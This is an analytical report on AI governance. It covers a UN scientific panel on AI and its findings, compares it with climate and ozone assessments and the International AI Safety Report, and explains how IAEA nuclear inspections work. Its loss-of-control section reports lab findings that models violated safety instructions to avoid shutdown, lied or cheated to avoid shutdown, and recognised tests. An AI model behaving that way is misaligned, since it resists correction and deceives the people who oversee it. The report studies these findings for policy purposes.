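The findings on cybersecurity are more concrete. Anthropic's model Mythos found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used advanced models to look for security bugs and fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The Panel relies on existing research, and it knows about the OpenBSD flaw because Anthropic chose to publish it. Mozilla's figures are better evidence because Mozilla used the models but did not build them, though it also volunteered the figures.

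On loss of control, the Panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory experiments, models have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are unreliable, and the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This is a strong statement for a panel whose 40 members had to agree on it, but it describes what could happen, and the members do not estimate how likely that is.

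The report could have supported two of its claims better. It cites a 2024 survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues for the claim that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown. For the claim that reliable control methods are lacking, it cites a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, published years before today's agents existed. Both claims may well be right, and the report cites more recent work on related points, such as models that recognise tests. But a sceptical government could easily attack the old citations.

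AI development is concentrated in a few countries and companies. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 per cent and the rest of the world has 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and all other countries together produced 13. Private firms built 91 per cent of all these models. The hardware depends on even fewer companies, because ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA each hold 80 per cent or more of the world market in their part of chip production.

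The computing figure is a share of the largest clusters that researchers know about, so it leaves out smaller sites and any secret ones. At the launch, a journalist wrongly described it as the two countries' control of roughly 90 per cent of "global AI computing power". The Panel makes the same mistake in a chart caption, which gives the United States' share of global capacity as close to 75 per cent. The difference matters when designing inspections, because a hidden cluster would be missing from these statistics.

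**States' capacity to evaluate models.** Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Even where governments have experts, they mainly see the data that developers choose to share, from tests that developers largely designed. Companies have begun to hold back models they consider too dangerous, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside checks them. The Panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" and contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess.

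Some better methods need deeper access to the model. For example, researchers can train a simple program to read a model's internal activity and predict whether the model is being honest. An outside evaluator can do this with a closed model only if the developer grants access to its internals. The Panel describes this problem but has no such access itself, and neither do most of the governments it advises.

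### What the Panel says nobody knows

The most important gap for oversight concerns biological and chemical weapons. Studies indicate that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use an engineered pathogen, but it is poorly understood how far this goes and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. The Panel adds that it cannot cover such misuse where it concerns the military domain. Its mandate would therefore cover misuse by a terrorist group but not an army's weapons programme.

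The members also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company commitments, and found little evidence about which work. The Panel therefore could not give a government a firm answer on, for example, whether mandatory testing reduces accidents.

Studies of young workers in the United States found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. Forecasts of AI's contribution to growth differ by an order of magnitude. Ressa told reporters that most of the gaps in the evidence are due to problems with access and standards, and Bengio wanted more money for independent research. These remedies would take time to help much, and the Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late to use it.

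### Criticism and replies

Several journalists at the launch thought the Panel should have gone further. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. He said the US government had just withdrawn and then reinstated two of Anthropic's models. A South African journalist asked whether the UN was doing the process backwards. AFP's reporter pointed to the UN's climate panel, which had spent decades describing a problem that governments had not solved.

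Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" the evidence, because people distort facts when they mix them with preferences. Ressa conceded that this might sound like a cop-out, but argued that a report without prescriptions is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila", and that prescriptions would come at the Dialogue in Geneva.

Bengio's argument is sound but incomplete. A panel that told the United States or China how to regulate its companies might not survive the 2027 review. Ressa's answer about Geneva is less convincing, since the Assembly set up the Dialogue for discussion and asked its co-chairs for a summary. If no other body prescribes policy, the division of labour leaves that work undone.

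The Panel is also less neutral than its co-chairs suggested. It calls a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of platforms "the most urgent governance shift required", and it writes that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. Many governments would call these recommendations. The Panel was more restrained on frontier models, where it set out the case for independent assessment in detail but left readers to draw the conclusion. This difference is hard to explain by any principle. The non-prescriptive rule seems to affect the Panel's tone more than its content, which leaves it more room to recommend policy than the journalists assumed.

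Forty people wrote the report in six weeks, and the haste shows in places. According to the summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives a figure of roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, and counts from 1940. The mistake has no bearing on frontier AI, but many like it would damage the panel's credibility, which is its only power. The co-chairs presented the report as a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded in Montreal, and that is a reasonable description of a text written so quickly.

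Bengio said that when the co-chairs met the Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and their own sovereignty. The Panel has promised briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and its next annual report will go to the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. It has not announced a brief on testing frontier models, but its list of topics is open and it can add one without anyone's approval.

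## Can scientific assessments keep pace with AI and change what governments do?

The Panel reports once a year on a technology that changes from month to month, and no government has to act on its findings. Scientists have advised governments on the climate and the ozone layer for more than thirty years, also without power to make them act. Governments largely followed the advice on ozone but have done much less on climate than the scientists thought necessary.

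### How the climate panel reaches agreement

Two UN bodies, one for the environment and one for meteorology, founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its authors assess existing research, as the AI Panel's members do, but on a far larger scale. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* puts the work at 782 authors and 66,000 peer-reviewed articles. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and the possible responses. Each follows the same procedure:

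1. Teams of authors draft the chapters, and any interested expert may comment.
2. The authors revise the chapters, draft a summary for policymakers, and send both to experts and governments.
3. After another revision, governments comment on the summary in writing.
4. Government delegates meet and go through the summary line by line until they all agree.

IPCC authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts, and their replies are published with the final report. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on its sixth assessment. Reviewers can still miss errors. The 2007 assessment wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within 25 years.

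In a separate factsheet, the IPCC (2024) explains that authors attend the final meeting to ensure that no change contradicts the science. Governments also accept the full report, but they negotiate only the wording of the summary, which is the part most people read.

In 2013 delegates fought over the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while meeting a given temperature goal. The amount is limited because warming rises almost in step with the total ever emitted. *Changing climate change* recounts that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the objectors, and that this was the last part of the summary to win approval. In 2023 Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. That session ended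 49 hours late, and IISD reported concerns about a "lack of inclusivity".

A government whose delegation has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later. Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, add that developing countries often regard "autonomous" science as science by the rich North for the rich North, and want some political control before they trust it. However, *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* argues that assessments on this scale are inevitably conservative and tend to leave out high-end estimates.

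The procedure is also slow. The first five assessments came out five to seven years apart, between 1990 and 2014, and the sixth was complete only in 2023. Each report can include studies that journals accept as late as one to three months before the final draft, so it is fairly current when it appears, but it then has to serve for years.

The IPCC has influenced what governments know and negotiate more than what their countries emit. According to *What is the IPCC’s assessment style and what shaped it?*, the IPCC's work underpinned the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. But Andresen and colleagues point out that emissions rose steadily after governments adopted the climate convention in 1992. They think the results would have been worse without the IPCC, which is plausible but hard to prove. President George W. Bush accepted the science but still rejected the Kyoto Protocol because he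 preferred voluntary measures.

### Why governments listened to the ozone panels

American scientists warned in 1974 that man-made gases could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 researchers discovered the "hole" over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits the production and use of these gases. Governments acted before the evidence was conclusive. Strong indications that the gases were the main cause of the thinning came in 1988, a year after the treaty.

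Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to review their control measures at least every four years, using expert assessments. Three panels write these assessments, covering the science, the environmental effects, and technology and economics. If the parties conclude that the limits are too weak, they can tighten them for gases already on the treaty's lists without negotiating a new treaty. Ozone assessments therefore go to parties that already have binding limits and a deadline for reviewing them.

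The parties also choose the questions. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) describes how they set the terms of each four-yearly assessment, receive yearly progress reports and give the technology panel extra tasks. For example, the panel evaluates requests for exemptions from countries that cannot yet do without a substance. Its five committees know the industries concerned, such as refrigeration and fire suppression. In 2025 the refrigeration committee met free of charge at the manufacturers Danfoss and Midea. This closeness risks bias, but it helps the experts learn which substitutes work. At a meeting that year, delegates relied on the panel's experts throughout the discussions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025).

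A better design alone is unlikely to make governments follow the AI Panel's advice. Andresen and colleagues compared six environmental regimes and concluded that the design of a scientific committee matters but is "seldom decisive". Ozone was the only global case in which decisions followed the advice, and circumstances helped a great deal. There were few producers, substitutes were available, and the United States pushed for strong rules. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them. In the biodiversity regime, scientists agreed just as firmly, but governments did not follow them.

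Frontier AI shares one of these advantages, since only a few companies make the leading models. It lacks the most important one, a safe substitute. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, but nobody can offer governments an equally capable model without the dangerous capabilities. The Panel also has no counterpart to Article 6. It presents its findings to the Dialogue, which has no limits to tighten and no obligation to respond.

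### A second AI assessment with the same chair

Like the Panel, the *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on AI. It began when governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England called for a shared scientific assessment. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. IISD notes that the British government commissioned the report. Its secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

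More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio, the Panel's co-chair. Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, each nominated an adviser, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text. A government that "backs" the report has therefore nominated an adviser but does not necessarily agree with the contents.

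The United States, which supported the first edition, is missing from the list. Bengio confirmed that it had declined to support the 2026 edition. Americans still took part as writers and senior advisers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts, but no major Chinese developer did.

A year between editions soon proved too long. Training models to reason step by step was new in January 2025, but by October every major developer was doing it. The first update appeared on 15 October 2025 (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

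| | *International AI Safety Report* | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yearly, plus two short updates in 2025 | Yearly, plus briefs when it sees a need |
| Latest evidence in the 2026 report | November 2025, for publication in February | May 2026, for publication in July |
| Access to evidence | Existing research; developers review drafts | Existing research; no right to company data |
| Government control | Participating governments nominate advisers, who cannot veto text | The General Assembly appoints members, who control the text |
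| Legitimacy | 29 countries and three organisations take part | All 193 UN members have a vote |

Both groups publish within about two months of their latest evidence, which the IPCC could hardly do with its rounds of government review. They are fast partly because governments don't have to approve their text, but this also makes it easy for any government to disown what they write. Line-by-line approval would be a poor remedy because it would add months and has not made every government accept the climate science. Andresen and colleagues observed in 2018 that Donald Trump appeared to reject the IPCC's consensus altogether.

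The Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* differ little in their access to evidence. Reviewers from the companies can correct mistakes about their own models, but they can also choose what to withhold. The Panel has a clear advantage in legitimacy on paper, because more than 160 UN members nominated nobody to advise on the report. The United States, which has the most frontier developers under its jurisdiction, has weakened both by objecting to the Panel's appointments and withdrawing its support from the report.

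Bengio's double role helps the two groups divide the work. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the Panel. But when both reports reach the same conclusion, a government should not count them as two fully independent confirmations. Anyone who distrusts Bengio's judgement also has a reason to discount both reports. This is a real risk because he argues publicly, as a researcher, for an international agreement on AI. The Panel's 39 other members and second co-chair limit his influence, but agreement between the reports would be more persuasive if the two groups were more separate.

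### How quickly a yearly report goes out of date

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) both estimate that the length of tasks the best AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs, doubles about every four months. At that rate, if agents could complete one-hour tasks on the day a report appeared, they could complete two-hour tasks after four months, four-hour tasks after eight months and eight-hour tasks after a year.

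If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Here that is 2^(12/4) = 2³ = 8. A government relying on the old report would prepare for agents that can do an hour's work alone, when the newest could do a full working day's work.

At the Panel's doubling time of 4.6 months, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about sixfold in a year. At its longer-run figure of 6.6 months, the length grows by a factor of about 3.5. Earlier data fit the faster rate. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the length rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, which implies a doubling time of at most four and a half months.

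The measurements are uncertain. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that limit. Earlier in the year, it corrected its method and cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. At the four-month doubling rate, a cut of that size equals less than six weeks of progress. The 16-hour limit matters more, because METR's current tasks cannot show whether the trend continues beyond it.

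The figure also depends on how often an agent has to succeed. The two-hour result from August 2025 is for tasks that agents completed in half of their attempts. In a report that used evidence up to late 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave only about half an hour for tasks that agents could complete reliably. Both numbers can be right, but a minister deciding whether agents could run a cyberattack or replace a programmer would draw different conclusions from them. Most of the tasks also come from software and research, so an eightfold increase in task length does not mean that the danger has grown eightfold.

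Many findings go out of date much more slowly. Developers will still be unable to recall open weights next year. Tests before release will probably still be an imperfect guide to behaviour afterwards, and companies will still have commercial reasons to withhold information. A yearly report is frequent enough for such findings, which are the ones a government needs most when it designs an institution.

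Reassuring findings are the most likely to become dangerously out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to permanently escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas. If a later model acquires those capabilities, relying on that judgement becomes dangerous, whereas a finding that models can discover software flaws will stay true. Assessments could best address this by giving every statement that AI cannot yet do something an expiry date or a list of test results that would overturn it.

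### The evidence dilemma

The speed of AI progress also worsens the "evidence dilemma", a term the Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) both use. Governments that act early may impose ineffective or even harmful rules, which can become entrenched. If they wait, the danger may arrive before they are ready, and in the worst case they may no longer be able to reduce it.

A rule based only on training compute illustrates the first risk. Once capabilities began to improve without bigger training runs, such a rule would have burdened some large but harmless models and missed some smaller, dangerous ones.

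When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards against biological weapons to new models in 2025, none of them had proof that the models were dangerous. If they had waited for proof, it might have come as an attack. Their decision was sensible but voluntary, and a less careful competitor could have taken the same uncertain test results as justification for releasing a model without safeguards.

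The *International AI Safety Report* describes two kinds of policy that could ease the dilemma. Under the first, governments or developers agree in advance on measures that take effect when particular evidence appears. For instance, a developer might have to strengthen its security once a model passes a specified test of biological knowledge. Under the second, developers must show that a model is safe enough before they release it. If the evidence is missing, the company best placed to produce it cannot release the model. Both policies depend on tests that measure the right thing, and either can fail if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

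Governments could also follow the ozone treaty's example by starting with modest rules and scheduling their revision. They could then act before they were certain, and a mistaken rule would do limited damage. For AI, a review every year, or whenever an expert body raised an alarm, would work better than one every four years.

### Faster reports and better evidence

There are many ideas for speeding up assessment. The Panel could use its briefs to provide the quarterly digests and early warnings that governments left out of the Compact. The updates to the *International AI Safety Report* show that a large group can produce a short document between editions, although each one takes time from unpaid or busy experts.

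Assessments can also cover possible future developments. For the 2026 edition, the OECD developed four scenarios for AI up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute contributed forecasts. A government could use these to identify which of its plans would fail if progress sped up, instead of waiting for the next measurement. The forecasts may be wrong, and officials could be tempted to plan for whichever scenario costs least.

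More frequent publication will not help if developers withhold the relevant results. One open question listed in the first edition was how policymakers can best get information about AI that bears on public safety. A quarterly digest of public research could still miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally. To learn about that model in time, the experts would also need a way to monitor developers, either through a reporting duty or through a government institute willing to share its findings.

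Tight budgets could make assessments less frequent. In July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat laid out a cost-saving option to replace the ozone panels' yearly progress reports with one every four years. Ozone experts might manage with that schedule, but the AI Panel, which also depends on a UN short of cash, could not.

### When governments agree on the facts and not on the policy

Andresen and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that it would be enough for the Panel to solve all these problems and tell every government, in good time, exactly how dangerous the newest models were. In their comparison, the strength of political conflict explained more about what governments did than the state of the science. Britain called the evidence on acid rain inconclusive when action would have been costly. Because the dispute over whaling was about values, the members of the whaling commission banned commercial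 whaling in 1982 even though their scientists had recommended something more selective.

Such conflict is common in AI. The United States and China compete for military and economic advantage, and Brookings, an American think tank, said the summits of mid-2026 revealed a widening divide between them. A government that believes it can win this competition may respond to a report on the power of frontier models by developing them faster.

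Bengio is more hopeful. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he says that growing evidence of danger makes him more optimistic about cooperation. He thinks an agreement is in countries' "rational interest" because each wants the other to follow some rules, as with nuclear weapons. His argument works where one country's accident or stolen model could also hurt its rivals. Evidence can help governments notice such a shared interest, but it does much less when they already understand the danger and disagree about who should give something up.

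The burden a proposed rule imposes therefore matters as much as the quality of the report. Replacing a refrigerant was manageable for a few industries, while replacing fossil fuels affects a country's whole economy. A rule that developers must test models before release is closer to the refrigerant case, because developers would lose only some time and perhaps some secrets. Leading countries would have to give up far more to halt frontier development, and scientific agreement alone is unlikely to persuade them.

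## How does the IAEA check on states, and how well has it worked?

The IAEA, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, checks whether governments keep their promises to contain nuclear dangers. It calls its system of accounting, inspection and analysis "safeguards". The agency has been good at checking what states declare, but for decades it was poor at finding what they hid. It improved a great deal at this in the 1990s, though it has never had the power to make a determined government comply.

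### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first official plan for international control of nuclear energy was far more ambitious than today's IAEA. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented it to the United Nations for the US government in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

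The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. Each government had good reason to distrust the other's proposal. Baruch's plan would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm before controls were in place. The plan failed in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

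In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency that would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully and monitor how they used it. The IAEA's statute followed in 1957. The new agency owned no mines or plants and could inspect only where a state had agreed to it. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, the earliest safeguards were tied to individual projects and sales. A country that bought an American reactor promised to use it peacefully, and inspectors checked that reactor and its fuel. The same country could lawfully build a second reactor itself and keep the inspectors out.

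The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, closed this gap for the states that joined. It rests on a bargain:

- The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.
- All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.
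- Every member kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an unequal bargain, and many non-nuclear states complain that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have not honoured their side of it. Those five admit inspectors only to civilian facilities they choose to offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built bombs.

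Countries with large civilian nuclear industries, including West Germany and Japan, also worried that inspectors would burden their companies and learn their trade secrets. They got a system in which inspectors mainly checked declared material at agreed points in declared plants. The agency could in theory demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it hardly used this right for two decades.

### What inspectors do

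Suppose a state without nuclear weapons runs a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. The state first declares its nuclear material and the plant's design. Under the original rule, it could wait to submit the design until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report on Iran by the IAEA's director general, explains that the current rule requires the design as soon as the government decides to build. Inspectors then compare the building with the drawings, ideally before construction hides the pipes.

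Once the plant is running, the operator keeps accounts of its plutonium much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock. At the end of each period, the inspectors work out:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the plant starts with 500 kg, receives 1,000 kg, ships 900 kg and has 595 kg left, 5 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, somebody may have measured badly, or somebody may have taken it.

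To judge whether such a gap matters, the agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. The agency also sets itself deadlines for detecting losses. Its goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran.

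Inspectors could not meet that deadline if they had to measure everything again on every visit, so they put numbered seals on containers they have already measured, and cameras on the doors and storage pools through which material could leave. If a seal is intact, they can trust the earlier measurement. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, says in Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) that inspectors returning to Iran would first aim to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

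During an inspection, the team counts items, weighs them, measures their radiation and sends samples to a laboratory. Because it picks items at random, it can have a good chance of detecting missing material without measuring every item. Suppose a store has 200 canisters that should each hold 1 kg of plutonium, and the state has emptied eight of them to obtain one significant quantity. If inspectors measure 60 canisters, the chance that they miss any particular one is 140 in 200, or 0.7. The chance that they miss all eight empty ones is about 0.7⁸, or 6 per cent, so they have a 94 per cent chance of catching the state. The calculation assumes that the inspectors know about the store.

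Since the 1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths to look for microscopic particles. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium leaves traces that are very hard to clean up, and the mix of isotopes in a single uranium particle can show its level of enrichment. These environmental samples can contradict a state's declaration even when every declared container is in its place.

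### What accounting cannot settle

Accounting works well for canisters and fuel rods, which inspectors can count. It works much less well in a plant where plutonium flows through tanks and pipes as a liquid and some of it ends up in the waste. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, close to the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, might measure it with an overall uncertainty of 1 per cent:

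0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

The accounts can therefore balance perfectly when someone has taken enough plutonium for ten bombs, and they can show 80 kg missing when no one has taken any.

Inspectors who want to be confident before they accuse anyone can detect only diversions much larger than 80 kg. Suppose they want to catch 95 per cent of diversions while wrongly accusing an honest operator in only 5 per cent of cases. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the usual measure of random error, a diversion must be at least about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. To detect 8 kg with the same confidence, they would need an overall uncertainty of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of what passes through the plant, and measurements at plants of this size are not nearly that precise.

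Balancing the accounts every month helps to some extent. About 667 kg passes through in a month, so 1 per cent is less than 7 kg, and a large, sudden theft would stand out. But a thief could take 700 g each month and have enough for a bomb within a year. A badly calibrated instrument also distorts every monthly balance in the same direction, so these errors add up.

This happened in Japan, which reported in 2003 that after 25 years of operation its older plant at Tokai had about 206 kg less plutonium than the records implied. It then recalculated the gap as 59 kg. Nobody found evidence of theft. Japan was cooperating fully, and even the smaller gap was more than seven significant quantities.

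At large plants the agency therefore adds evidence that doesn't depend on the balance. Inspectors can be present year-round, install their own instruments in the process line and watch the few routes by which plutonium could leave. They can then report that they saw no sign of diversion, which is a weaker claim than saying that all the plutonium is there.

### Looking for what a state has not declared

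None of this helps find a second plant that the state never declared. According to NTI, three cases persuaded governments to deal with the problem: Iraq's secret programme, South Africa's disclosure of its dismantled one, and North Korea's false declarations. In 1997 the agency's Board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state may choose to sign.

A state with an Additional Protocol must also tell the agency about activities that involve little or no nuclear material, such as uranium mining, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors may visit these and other places, normally with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. Analysts in Vienna compare the inspectors' findings with satellite images, trade records, scientific publications and tips from member states' intelligence services.

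According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols. Where the protocol applies and the evidence is good enough, the agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The EU told the Board in June 2026 that the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63. The EU also complained that some countries with little nuclear material still use an outdated, lighter version of their agreement, which leaves the agency unable to draw any conclusion about them. Being "under safeguards" can therefore mean anything from continuous inspection of a large industry to almost no contact with the agency.

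### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The agency's staff establish the facts, and the director general reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states that votes on whether a state has failed to comply. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with regional balance in mind.

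If the Board finds non-compliance, Article XII.C of the statute requires it to report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, but sets no deadline. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, says the Board put off reporting Iran three times after finding it in non-compliance in June 2025. The Board can cut or suspend the agency's assistance to a state on its own. The full membership can suspend a state's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it. Sanctions or force require the Security Council's approval, which a permanent member can veto.

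This makes states accountable in Bovens's sense, with the Board as the forum. The consequences are the weak part, because they depend on how the Security Council's permanent members view the accused state.

### Staff, money and workload

The agency has 181 member states and about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026), but only a minority of the staff work on safeguards. The others work on areas such as reactor safety and cancer treatment.

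Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and more than 24,000 seals checked. The IAEA says its field work in 2024 covered over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. That works out at about 38 people worldwide on an average day.

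Safeguards funding is also modest. In the early 2020s, the regular budget for safeguards was roughly 150 million euros a year, out of about 400 million for the whole agency, plus voluntary contributions. Member states have long resisted increases above inflation, while, according to an IAEA brochure, the amount of material and the number of facilities under the agency's mandate keep growing.

### Four cases

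The best-known cases look quite different once detection and enforcement are kept apart.

| State | Detection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Failed: inspectors visited the main site and missed the programme | Succeeded, but only after a war |
| South Africa | Not tested: the government disclosed its bombs after dismantling them | Not needed |
| North Korea | Succeeded in 1992, through laboratory analysis | Failed: it left the treaty and tested a bomb |
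| Iran | Late: an opposition group exposed the programme, and inspectors then filled in much of it | Mixed until 2018; by late 2026 inspectors had lost sight of the uranium |

**Iraq** belonged to the NPT and regularly admitted inspectors to its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where they checked the declared fuel and found it in order. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The scale of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. They uncovered and dismantled the programme over several years. They had the Council's full backing and were dealing with a defeated government, which are more favourable conditions than any other inspectors have had.

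**South Africa** built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the NPT, so it broke no treaty promise and the agency had no general right to inspect. It dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors then had to establish whether it had declared all of its highly enriched uranium. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, visited the former weapons sites and found no sign that anything was missing. The case is good evidence that inspectors can check a complicated history when the government wants them to succeed, but it is little evidence of how they would do when the government doesn't.

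**North Korea** tried to deceive the inspectors and failed. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. One form of plutonium decays into americium, so a laboratory can use the proportion of the two to estimate when the plutonium was separated. The agency's samples pointed to several separations over several years, and American satellite images showed what looked like hidden waste sites. In early 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

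The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which merely urged North Korea to reconsider. In 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, with inspectors monitoring the freeze. When the deal collapsed eight years later, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. Inspectors worked there again from 2007 to 2009 but have not been back since. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists readiness to return "if and when requested" among the agency's objectives.

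**Iran** shows how much inspectors can find out and how quickly they can lose access. An opposition group exposed its secret nuclear programme in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at an electrical plant the following year. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to stop certain nuclear activities, then imposed several rounds of sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the sanctions in return for unusually extensive inspections and limits on enrichment. Iran was keeping to the limits, according to the agency's reports, when the United States withdrew in 2018. As American sanctions returned, Iran gradually stopped complying. In February 2021 it stopped applying its Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops.

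Inspectors had meanwhile found uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, and after years of unsatisfactory answers the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, but Iran declared it void ten weeks later. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

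Before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and it had verified all but 8 kg of this. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235 (0.6 × 440.9), or more than ten significant quantities, consistent with the ten potential weapons reported in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. A year later the agency could no longer say how much uranium there was or where it was. In February 2026 its analysts saw vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but nobody could go in to look. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant whose exact location the agency does not know.

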